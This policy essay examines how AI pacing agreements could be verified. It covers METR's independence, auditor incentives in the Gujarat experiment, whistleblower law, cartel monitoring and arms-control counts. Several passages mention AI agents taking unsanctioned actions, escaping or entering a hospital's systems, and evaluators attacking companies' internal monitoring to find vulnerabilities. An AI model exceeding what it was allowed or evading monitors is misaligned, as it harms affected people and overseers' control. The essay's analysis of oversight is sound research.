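Four days after Amodei named METR as a possible embedded evaluator, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, citing personal ties, staff, money and authority.

METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR. METR told the press that it had about 35 employees, only some of whom evaluate models, while Anthropic has thousands.

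Gyges points out that METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts tokens, which the companies sell for cash. METR is also indirectly linked to Anthropic through donors. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, has major backers who invested in Anthropic, and its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. Coefficient Giving funded the organisation from which METR split off. More recently, METR received $10 million from a RAND programme that Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspects that this money was always likely to go to METR but admits having no proof.

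Anthropic can also end the arrangement at any time. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that governments place in banks. Gyges considers the comparison badly misleading, because a bank can't remove its supervisor.

METR's published work eases some concerns about evaluators' independence and small teams. In May, METR (2026) wrote that an earlier Anthropic risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion, and criticised the size and framing of the staff survey behind it. In its November review, METR questioned Anthropic's claim to be below the threshold. An evaluator protecting its friends would be unlikely to publish either criticism. Small teams can also find real faults. METR reports that one of its employees spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities, and that one METR employee and one from Redwood Research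 did the same at OpenAI in October.

METR can also afford to grow, since it recently raised about $71 million in commitments. That should make free tokens less important to it, but it would still struggle to study unreleased models if the companies stopped inviting it.

The objection about authority is much stronger. METR has said in the past that it did not mean to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. Its Anthropic report exists because Anthropic wanted it, and a developer with more to hide needn't invite anyone. METR's criticism is good evidence about the companies that let it in, but provides little evidence about others. METR's terms would not let it demand a document or stay after Anthropic asked it to leave.

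Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to publicly review its conflicts of interest. This would be cheap and would help readers judge the personal and financial ties. Giving an evaluator authority that a company can't revoke would require a contract or a law.

### Random auditors in Gujarat

It is hard to measure how much an auditor's independence matters, because strict auditors and honest companies may choose each other. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, avoided this problem with a two-year experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat.

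Gujarat required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit from a private firm. The plants chose the auditors and paid them. The researchers randomly divided 473 plants into two groups and left one group under the usual system. For the other they made three changes at once:

- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool.
- A second team went back to a random sample of plants soon after the audit and repeated the measurements, so the researchers could see whether each auditor had been accurate.

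In the second year they also paid auditors more for accurate reports.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke, while the second team found that 59% did. The false readings clustered just below the legal limit. Auditors working under the new rules were about 80% less likely to report a polluting plant as compliant. The same audit firms often worked in both groups, so the improvement came from the incentives, not from choosing more honest auditors.

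The plants then polluted less. An index of their emissions fell by about a fifth of a standard deviation, with most of the reduction coming from the worst polluters. The plants had reason to think the regulator would now see their real emissions, and the regulator could order a plant to close or cut off its power and water.

| Feature | Usual system in Gujarat | Experiment | External audits under the Accord |
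|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | Chance | The company |
| Who pays | The plant | A central pool | The company that hires the auditor |
| Re-checks | Not systematic | A random sample | None required |
| Penalty for a bad result | The regulator can fine or close the plant | The same | None |

The Accord therefore resembles the failed system in how auditors are chosen and paid. Its companies, like the plants, want a good result, and the other five may not hire an auditor that embarrasses one of them. If an audit is worth $2 million a year and a critical report makes the auditor 30 percentage points more likely to lose the work, the report costs the auditor $600,000 a year on average.

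An AI developer might also report a figure just under a limit. The Gujarat researchers could recognise false readings because so many plants' readings were slightly below the same limit. Anthropic's 1.97 is a single figure with a published dispute about how to interpret it, so it can't show such a pattern. Twenty audit results all slightly below a company's threshold would be much more suspicious.

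The comparison has limits. Anyone with the right instrument can measure dust in a chimney, and a second team can repeat the measurement a few weeks later. AI auditors have no standard instrument for measuring whether a model would deceive its developer, so two honest auditors may disagree. There are also far fewer AI auditors. If only six organisations could do the work and two had conflicts of interest, a random draw would choose among four, and a company could guess fairly well which one it would get.

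Because the researchers made their changes together, the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Re-checks might be the easiest for AI companies to adopt. If a second team repeated one test in five, chosen at random, an auditor who had faked ten tests would have about an 11% chance of escaping notice. A central pool would be simple too. The six signatories could each pay in $5 million a year and let a neutral body hire the auditors. Companies would resist random assignment the most, since they would have to open their systems to an organisation they hadn't chosen and might not trust with their secrets.

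State law may settle some of this. SB 53 doesn't require outside audits, but Illinois will require AI developers to be audited from 2028. If the developers choose and pay the auditors, the auditors will have the same incentives as in Gujarat's old system, although with a legal duty behind the audits. California's register of AI auditors could help by giving a regulator a list to draw from at random and a way to strike off an auditor whose work failed a re-check, though being on the register doesn't make an auditor independent.

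### A count made by a government tester

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, does better on the first two tests because no developer selects it or pays for it. In evaluations from August 2026, it counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs (8.2%). Because the sample is small, the true share of runs with such actions could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 15%.

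AISI's staff did the counting, so the figure doesn't depend on what a developer was willing to disclose. It also has a denominator, which most company tallies lack. If AISI gives a later model the same tasks and counts the same way, the two rates should be comparable.

Like the escape rate for Opus 5.5, the figure doesn't show how many incidents a developer had in its own tests, which may be less tempting than AISI's or use different safeguards. A company that reported 50 incidents could be hiding thousands more or none. AISI's monitoring can also miss incidents.

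The 122 transcripts could still help test a company's tally indirectly. AISI could give them to the company without saying which ones contained unsanctioned actions, and see what the company's monitors flagged. If the monitors caught 12 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, their detection rate for such actions would be about 63%. If they also flagged 28 of the 112 clean runs, the company would have a serious problem with false alarms. With only 19 actions, the detection estimate would be rough, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 40% to 85%, but it would still be better evidence than the company's own assurance that its monitoring works.

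AISI, like METR, depends on developers' cooperation for access to unreleased models. It can test released models without special access, but it can't count the incidents that happened inside a company the month before.

### What employees can report

Employees may know about incidents that outsiders haven't thought to ask about, or know that a company showed its auditor cleaner logs than the ones its engineers use. They risk their jobs and possibly their shares by reporting this, which is why California's SB 53 includes whistleblower protections.

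A developer may not punish a covered employee for reporting that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that it has violated SB 53. It also may not use a contract to prevent such a report. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the information is true. An employee who sues over retaliation must first show that the report contributed to it. The developer then has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons without the report.

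Violations include failing to report a critical safety incident, failing to follow the company's own published safety framework, and making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The law could therefore protect someone who revealed that a serious incident was missing from a company's reports to the state.

Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must give the person who made a report monthly updates on the investigation, and brief their officers and directors every quarter. From 2027, the attorney general will publish an anonymised, aggregated summary of whistleblower reports each year.

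The protection has several gaps:

- **Who it covers.** The SB 53 provisions cover employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A data-centre engineer who notices that someone has relabelled a training run probably isn't one of them. California's general whistleblower law protects other employees who report a suspected legal violation to the government, but it doesn't help much if the danger is legal. Contractors, who do a lot of AI testing, are outside SB 53's definition.
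- **What it covers.** A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Anthropic's visa applications are nowhere near that. Breaking the White House Accord, or a future pacing agreement, isn't a violation of SB 53 either, unless the company has also written the same promise into its safety framework.
- **Who can receive the report.** The law lists the attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's managers, and colleagues with the power to investigate or correct the problem. It doesn't list journalists, rival developers or the other parties to an agreement.

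Embedded evaluators aren't on that list either, though they may be the outsiders an employee sees every day. If an OpenAI engineer told Apollo about a disabled monitor, SB 53 might not protect the engineer, and Apollo couldn't publish the account without an attestation or other proof. The evaluators also lack this protection, because they aren't employees of the developer. A developer would most likely punish a troublesome evaluator by revoking their access.

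An agreement could fix much of this without new legislation. The companies could promise not to punish any employee or contractor who reports a suspected breach to an embedded evaluator or a neutral body, and write this into their employment contracts so that the employee could enforce it in court. They could also agree not to remove an evaluator within, say, six months of a critical report unless the neutral body consents.

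## How disputed counts affect an agreement's stability

An embedded evaluator or a protected employee may reveal a breach, but no court enforces the White House Accord, and a pacing agreement might not be enforceable in court either. The parties would then have to enforce it themselves, mainly by threatening to stop complying if someone else does. If the figures are unreliable, the parties will sometimes retaliate against a company that did nothing wrong, and a company that cheats will sometimes go unpunished.

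### Keeping an agreement without a court

Game theorists call this kind of situation a repeated game. In a single round, each company does best by cheating, whatever the others do. If the same companies meet again every quarter, a company thinking of cheating also has to consider what it will lose when the others respond.

Suppose a pacing agreement is worth $20 million a quarter more to each company than racing, and each company values a dollar next quarter at 95 cents today. An agreement that lasted forever would be worth $400 million to each company, with $380 million of that coming from future quarters. If everyone notices cheating immediately and the agreement then ends for good, a company will comply unless it can gain more than $380 million by cheating for one quarter.

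When the figures are imperfect, a company will comply if

**gain from cheating ≤ 0.95 × (rise in the chance of a response) × (what a response costs the cheat)**

Poor monitoring weakens the deterrent against cheating because a violation is less likely to provoke a response. False alarms also weaken it by making the agreement more likely to collapse. If the agreement will probably collapse next year anyway, a company has less to lose by cheating now.

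Companies also have reasons to comply that this calculation leaves out, such as fear of disaster or the risk that employees would resign over a violation. But an agreement that relied entirely on such motives wouldn't need figures.

### Responses when nobody cheated

*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models a cartel whose members can't see how much the others sell. They see only the market price, which falls if a member secretly sells too much or if customers want less. The members agree that whenever the price drops below a set level, they will compete hard for a fixed period and then go back to cooperating.

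In the model's equilibrium nobody cheats, so every price war follows a drop in demand. The members know this but still have to start the price war. If they excused a low price because demand was probably weak, each of them could secretly sell more and blame the low price on demand.

An agreement that treated high incident counts as evidence of neglected safety controls would have the same problem. Suppose six companies all keep their promises and each averages four incidents a quarter. If incidents happen independently and at a steady rate, they follow a Poisson distribution, in which the chance of exactly k incidents is

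**e^(−4) × 4^k ÷ k!**

A compliant company has about a 5% chance of having eight or more incidents in a quarter. If eight incidents trigger a response, at least one of the six companies will trigger it in 27% of quarters and 72% of years, even if all of them comply. A company that has let its controls slip and averages eight incidents a quarter will trigger it in only 55% of quarters.

The parties could raise the trigger or count over a longer period:

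| Trigger | Chance that a compliant company triggers a response within a year | Chance of catching a company that averages 8 a quarter, within a year |
|---|---|---|
| 8 or more in a quarter | 72% | 96% |
| 10 or more in a quarter | 18% | 74% |
| 26 or more in a year | 8% | 88% |

With a trigger of ten, the chance of catching the careless company in any one quarter falls to 28%. The yearly count does better than that trigger in both columns, but nobody can act on it until the company has been careless for a year. Amodei thought a more capable swarm of agents might do catastrophic damage within six to twelve months. If a company neglected its controls for only half the year, the yearly count would catch it about 37% of the time.

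According to Harrington and Montero (2014), the members of a cartel in lysine, an animal feed additive, reported their sales every month but enforced their quotas every quarter. AI companies could likewise exchange figures often, to ask questions early, but wait for more data before penalising anyone.

False alarms also do a lot of damage to the incentive to comply. The next table uses the same six companies and the same $20 million a quarter:

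| What happens | Value of the agreement to each company | Largest one-quarter gain from cheating that it deters |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect figures; cheating ends the agreement | $400 million | $380 million |
| 8 incidents in a quarter end the agreement | $65 million | $24 million |
| 8 incidents in a quarter suspend it for a year | $205 million | $14 million |
| 10 incidents in a quarter end the agreement | $210 million | $53 million |

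Suspending the agreement instead of ending it makes the agreement more valuable but weakens the threat that deters cheating. Raising the trigger to ten catches far fewer cheats but still deters more cheating, because companies have more reason to protect an agreement that is likely to survive. Companies that want a strict agreement may therefore be wrong to demand a low trigger.

Real incidents would probably cause more false alarms than a Poisson distribution predicts, because they cluster and companies' testing varies from quarter to quarter. A response that depends on self-reported incidents also penalises honest companies for reporting them. The example works best for counts made by outsiders, or for a quantity such as computing power that an auditor can compare with other records.

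### Counting soldiers in Vienna

In 1973, NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet Union's military alliance, began talks in Vienna on cutting their forces in central Europe. The Mutual and Balanced Force Reductions talks, as they were called, ended without an agreement on 2 February 1989, according to Hansard (1989), the record of the British Parliament.

By 1978 both sides accepted that each should end up with about 700,000 ground troops in the area, but they disagreed about how many the East already had. According to *Negotiating European Security* (Brady, 1981), the Warsaw Pact said in 1976 that it had 805,000, while Western estimates were more than 150,000 higher. The East would therefore have to withdraw 105,000 soldiers by its own count and over 260,000 by the West's.

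Different counting rules may explain some of the gap. The West counted everyone in an army uniform, whereas the East counted people who did jobs that ground forces normally do. NATO asked for figures on individual divisions to locate the difference. The East replied that NATO was using the dispute to learn how Eastern forces were organised. When both sides updated their figures in 1980, the gap was about the same.

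NATO also had trouble proving its own figure. *MBFR Options* (1983), a secret American paper by the IG on NATO Conventional Forces and Arms Control, states that US intelligence could not count men directly and inferred their number from the units it could identify. US intelligence was confident it could detect a violation big enough to threaten NATO, but had low confidence that it could promptly detect one of up to several tens of thousands of men.

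That paper considered letting the two sides postpone agreement on the figures and inspect a random sample of units. NATO moved toward this in December 1985, when it proposed withdrawing 5,000 American and 11,500 Soviet soldiers first and then inspecting the remaining forces. Jonathan Dean, who had led the US delegation, welcomed the offer in The Christian Science Monitor's *Soviets and US -- edging closer to an agreement at Vienna*. He thought that NATO was asking for too many inspections, but that sampling could settle a dispute that years of argument had not settled.

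The dispute was so damaging because the contested count determined how much each side had to give up. The gap between the two sides' counts was larger than the entire cut the East would have made on its own figures. Inspectors might have settled the dispute, but the East wouldn't admit them before reductions began, and for years NATO wouldn't make reductions without agreed figures.

The dispute over figures may not be the only reason the talks failed to produce an agreement. Brady writes that the West had wanted the talks partly to resist pressure in Congress to bring American troops home, while the East agreed to them in exchange for a separate conference on European security. Governments that benefit from negotiating don't necessarily need an agreement, and a dispute over data gives them an acceptable reason for not reaching one.

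Just before the talks ended, the Warsaw Pact published much fuller figures on both alliances. It put manpower at 3.6 million for itself and 3.7 million for NATO, whereas NATO had earlier put them at 3.1 million and 2.2 million. Most of the difference came from the Warsaw Pact's inclusion of naval and air force personnel, according to the Los Angeles Times' *East Bloc Reveals Troop Strength Data*. The Warsaw Pact also reported having 59,500 tanks, 8,000 more than NATO had estimated. American officials thought the numbers were "in the right ballpark", according to the Los Angeles Times' *East Bloc Data on Conventional Forces May Ease Talks*.

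The treaty that followed, on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), limited equipment such as tanks and aircraft, which are easier to count than people. Its counts were also disputed. When the parties signed it in November 1990, the Soviet Union's data differed from its 1988 figures by 20,000 to 40,000 items, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The negotiators settled the dispute within months, after two documents supported the Soviet explanation.

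A smaller quantity of equipment caused more trouble. The Soviet Union had assigned some of it to naval infantry, coastal defence and other units that it said the treaty didn't cover. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the US secretary of state announced in February 1991 that the president would not submit the treaty to the Senate while this continued. Documents showing where a tank was couldn't settle whether a tank belonging to the navy should count.

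A pacing agreement could fail for either reason. If each company promised to cut its capabilities research by 30%, the companies would argue about the starting level, as in Vienna. A common ceiling would avoid some of this, because inspectors would only have to check where each company ended up. But a company could still move a research project into an exempt category, as the Soviet Union did with its tanks. AI companies would also have to settle such arguments much faster than the 15 years the Vienna talks lasted, because the models in dispute would be obsolete by then.

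### Oil quotas and outside estimates

OPEC, the organisation of oil-exporting countries, avoids part of this problem by judging its members' output mainly on outside estimates. It averages figures from several consultancies and trade publications, which it calls secondary sources, and publishes the averages alongside the members' own figures in its monthly report.

OPEC members sometimes reject outside estimates of their production. In October 2016 Iraq claimed to be producing about 4.8 million barrels a day, while outside sources estimated just under 4.6 million. OPEC was about to set production cuts from a baseline, so Iraq had reason to want the higher number. That November it accepted a cut of 210,000 barrels a day from the outside figure, to about 4.35 million. Measured from Iraq's own figure, the cut was about twice as large.

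The disagreement therefore had much the same effect on Iraq's obligation as the troop dispute had on the Warsaw Pact's, yet OPEC reached a deal within weeks. Its members badly wanted higher prices, and they already had a common measure that no single member controlled. Outsiders can also track the tankers that carry oil, and buyers know how much they have bought. An error of a few per cent affects a country's income without leaving it open to invasion.

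Despite OPEC's method, several members, including Iraq, have repeatedly exceeded their quotas and then promised to compensate with later cuts. Angola left the organisation after a dispute over its quota, which outside consultants' assessments had helped to set. OPEC and its allies also choose which sources to use. In 2022 they dropped the International Energy Agency, which represents oil-consuming countries, and they have changed the list again since.

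For AI, the closest equivalent would be a panel of several groups that estimated each developer's computing power from chip sales, electricity use and satellite images of data centres. The parties could agree to use the panel's average even if they disliked it. The panel would be less able to tell what the chips were being used for, and it would have hardly any way to count incidents inside a company, because outsiders can rarely observe them.

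### Cartels that trusted their members' reports

Some cartels have successfully relied on self-reported sales figures. Harrington and Skrzypacz's *Private Monitoring and Communication in Cartels* (2011) describes how five lysine producers divided up the market from the early 1990s until mid-1995. In 1992 Ajinomoto was entitled to sell 73,500 tons, Archer Daniels Midland 48,000, and the other three smaller amounts. Each company sent its monthly sales to an Ajinomoto executive, who compiled a scorecard for the cartel's quarterly meetings.

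In the lysine cartel, a company that sold more than its quota had to buy lysine from companies that had sold less. Other cartels had similar rules. A citric acid cartel hired Swiss auditors to check the reports, and in 1991 it decided that one member should buy 7,000 tons from another. The International Steel Agreement of 1926 charged countries $4 for each ton above their quota and paid them $2 for each ton below it. A country that exceeded its quota by 10,000 tons would have owed $40,000, a much milder consequence than the end of the agreement.

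An earlier model by Harrington and Skrzypacz (2007) helps to explain these payments. In this model, the members of a cartel can see each other's sales but not each other's prices. The cartel can't hold together by punishing all members equally, but it can if companies with high sales pay those with low sales.

Such payments give every member a reason to report lower sales than it made, and some did. Ajinomoto hid 3,500 tons, about 5% of its 1992 quota, from the cartel's auditors. But hiding sales also lowers the reported total. Harrington and Skrzypacz show that members will report truthfully if a low total makes the cartel more likely to break down and if they care enough about future profits. Members don't gain by exaggerating either, because a total higher than customers could have bought also risks a breakdown.

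This means that the cartel must sometimes collapse after a month that really was bad, even though everyone told the truth, for the same reason as in Green and Porter's model. The cartel works only if demand is fairly steady. In a simple version of the model where all totals within a range are equally likely, the highest possible total must be less than twice the lowest for a cartel of four companies, and less than one and a half times the lowest for a cartel of six.

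Nobody could estimate the six Accord signatories' true number of incidents within such a narrow range. Farmers' total demand for lysine is fairly predictable, but outsiders don't know in advance how many incidents to expect. Harrington and Skrzypacz note that a seller can prove a sale with an invoice but can't prove that it made no others. A developer can likewise document an incident but not the absence of one.

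Paying companies for low incident counts would therefore be a bad idea, because it would reward them for not looking for incidents. Compensation makes more sense for computing power, where meters and purchase records limit how much a company can hide. A developer that used 20% of its compute for capabilities research under a 15% cap could use 10% the next quarter. This would offset the excess without a payment to a competitor, which antitrust authorities would probably object to even more than the cap.

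One useful idea from the cartels is to treat an unusually low incident total as a warning. If a company's agents ran for twice as many hours as last year but it reported half as many incidents, an auditor should test its monitoring. The low total could also mean that fewer incidents occurred, so it justifies a test but not a penalty.

(Lysine buyers paid for the cartel's success through higher prices. The methods that make a pacing agreement hold together would work just as well for an agreement that harmed the public.)

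### What inspection can give away

Parties often refuse better inspection, even though it would reduce false alarms and settle many disputes. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that inspectors who can see enough to reassure one side may also learn enough to endanger the other.

In one model of arms control, one state may arm in secret and the other may monitor it. Monitoring has to be good enough to deter the first state from cheating, but reveal so little about its weaknesses that the second would rather keep the agreement than exploit them. Suppose inspectors need at least a 60% chance of detecting a breach to deter it. If the inspected state could tolerate inspections with up to a 70% chance of detection, the two sides can settle on a level between 60% and 70%. If it could tolerate only 50%, no agreement is possible even though both sides want one.

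A refusal to admit inspectors is poor evidence of guilt. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspections. Some of the sites were Saddam Hussein's palaces, and information about them would have been useful to the United States, which was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials mostly concluded that he was hiding weapons.

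Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspection because it didn't want France to find out how low its stocks of war material were. The great powers did limit their battleships, which took years to build and which spies could count from outside the shipyard.

The United States and the Soviet Union dealt with this problem in the 1980s, in the treaty that banned their land-based intermediate-range missiles. The Americans first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised they couldn't accept such inspections of their own factories. They later proposed intrusive inspections at a single production site, with a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving the site was of the banned type without revealing details of other missiles. The Soviet Union could still have hidden some violations, but both sides thought the arrangement was good enough.

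Coe and Vaynman's theory fits these cases well, but they chose the cases and judged for themselves how severely secrecy and inspection conflicted in each. The arms races they discuss account for almost 40% of military spending in the past two centuries, but this doesn't mean that fear of inspection caused that much spending. Their model leaves out false alarms. They note that a modest number wouldn't change the results much, but that more would make agreements harder to sustain.

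AI companies face a similar conflict, although they worry about being copied rather than attacked. An auditor can count a company's chips without learning much that its competitors don't already know, but may have to read the company's best ideas to check whether a project is safety or capabilities research. Incident logs fall in between. What an agent did to an outside website is rarely a trade secret, but attackers might learn about a weakness the company hasn't fixed from a log of how the agent escaped. Anthropic's redactions of METR's report were a mild case of the same problem.

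Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, argue that arms control inspectors have the most trouble when civilian and military versions of a technology look alike and when the technology is built into much of the economy and the armed forces. Both conditions apply to AI. The same chips can be used to answer customers' questions and train a new model on the same day.

The best equivalent of the missile sensor would be a tool that read a company's job logs on the company's own machines and released only the share of compute that went to capabilities research. Everyone would have to trust the tool, and the company would also have to trust that the tool released nothing else.

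Fist and colleagues worry less about disclosure. They think leading developers in the United States and China already understand most general measures of AI progress, so publishing them would change little. They make an exception for new breakthroughs that foreign companies lack. This is a reasonable case for publishing industry trends, but an inspector checking a disputed project may see such a breakthrough.

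### The channel between the United States and China

The conflict is worse between governments. Two American companies can sign a confidentiality agreement with an auditor and sue if the auditor leaks information. An American inspector in a Chinese data centre might discover how the owner had obtained restricted chips, and a Chinese inspector in an American one might learn how to steal a model.

The United States and China have begun with a less demanding arrangement. On 25 September 2026, after Trump's summit with Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios. China's statement the next day called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November.

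An incident channel doesn't limit how fast either country develops AI, so it can be useful without inspectors. Suppose an American developer's agent enters a Chinese hospital's computers. If the developer quickly reported which systems the agent had reached, the hospital could compare the report with its own logs. The report might also persuade China that the intrusion wasn't a deliberate attack. It would have to be quick and specific, but it wouldn't have to be part of a complete count.

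Both governments would still have reasons to stay quiet. Asking about an intrusion reveals that a government detected it, and perhaps how. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar dilemma for states with evidence of cheating. If they publish what they know, they may be unable to detect it next time. A government could also describe a deliberate attack as a runaway agent, and the other side might have no way to tell.

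If the dialogue ever turned to limits on development, the totals and the means of checking them would matter much more. The naval treaties suggest starting with limits on things each side can already see from outside, such as the size of data centres. Limits on research inside data centres would need some of the hardware checks that engineers are still developing.

### Handling a disputed figure

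**Agreed counting rules** are the easiest remedy, and parties need them before any of the others. They would have helped in the Vienna talks, where both sides had defensible definitions of a soldier. But negotiators can foresee which definition will favour them, so the argument may start earlier. Rules also become outdated when agents keep finding new ways to misbehave.

Holland & Knight describe an approach that needs fewer counts. A model that shows a certain ability, such as a set success rate at exploiting software flaws, has to pass agreed safety certifications before the company can develop it further. The parties would then argue about one test instead of hundreds of incidents. But, as with a limit on perplexity, a company might prefer its model to do badly on that test.

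Reporting ranges instead of single figures makes it harder to mistake noise for cheating. An auditor might report that a company used between 14% and 22% of its compute for capabilities research. But if the cap is 15%, it falls inside that range, and the agreement needs a rule for deciding whether the company is in breach. If a company is in breach only when the whole range is above the cap, it gains from keeping poor records, because they widen the range. If it is in breach when any part of the range is above the cap, an honest company has to stay well below the cap. A fair compromise would be to treat a company as compliant when the cap falls inside its range, but only if it met a minimum standard of record-keeping.

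A neutral body could review confidential evidence and settle disputes over counts. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the CFE Treaty had a joint group to handle ambiguities and disputes over verification, but its members represented the parties, so it was more a forum for discussion than an independent judge. Coe and Vaynman think a third party could in principle remove the conflict between inspection and secrecy by learning everything and revealing only whether a state had complied. But they object that each side must believe the body is impartial and that the other side hasn't infiltrated it, and the CIA's use of inspections in Iraq gives states good reason to fear infiltration. AI companies might have similar doubts about staff who could later work for a competitor. OPEC's changes to its list of sources suggest another risk, that parties will replace a body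 whose findings they don't like.

Better judges will still make mistakes, so agreements can use **graduated responses**. In the example with six companies, a quarter with eight or more incidents could lead only to an audit, and a penalty could require a second such quarter in the same year. At least one compliant company would then face a penalty in about 8% of years, compared with 72% if a single such quarter were enough. A company averaging eight incidents a quarter would have about a 75% chance of a penalty within a year. A yearly trigger of 26 incidents has about the same rate of false alarms and catches more offenders, but a graduated scheme can start an audit after three months.

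A company could plan to break the rules once a year and treat the audit as a cost of business, because three months of unrestricted work might be worth far more to it than the auditor's fee. The response to serious breaches, such as secretly training a model far above an agreed limit, would therefore have to skip the early steps. The parties would then argue about which breaches are serious, but these arguments should be rarer.

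A rule requiring consultation before withdrawal would make a party that wanted to leave present its evidence and then wait, say, 60 days. During that time, the accused company could produce its logs, or admit a mistake and repair it. The rule is most useful after a false alarm, when the accuser might otherwise start racing. But it also gives a company that really is cheating more time to cheat, and the accuser may quietly prepare to race while the talks go on.

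Consultation can also become a way to avoid a decision. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that Washington is reluctant to act on its opponents' violations because it wants to protect the arms control process, and that it keeps observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped. This is a sceptic's view of American policy, but Norway's silence about Soviet whaling shows that governments can leave violations unchallenged. A fixed deadline would help, as would letting the accuser suspend a matching part of its own obligations during the 60 days, provided that an outside evaluator had first found the evidence credible.
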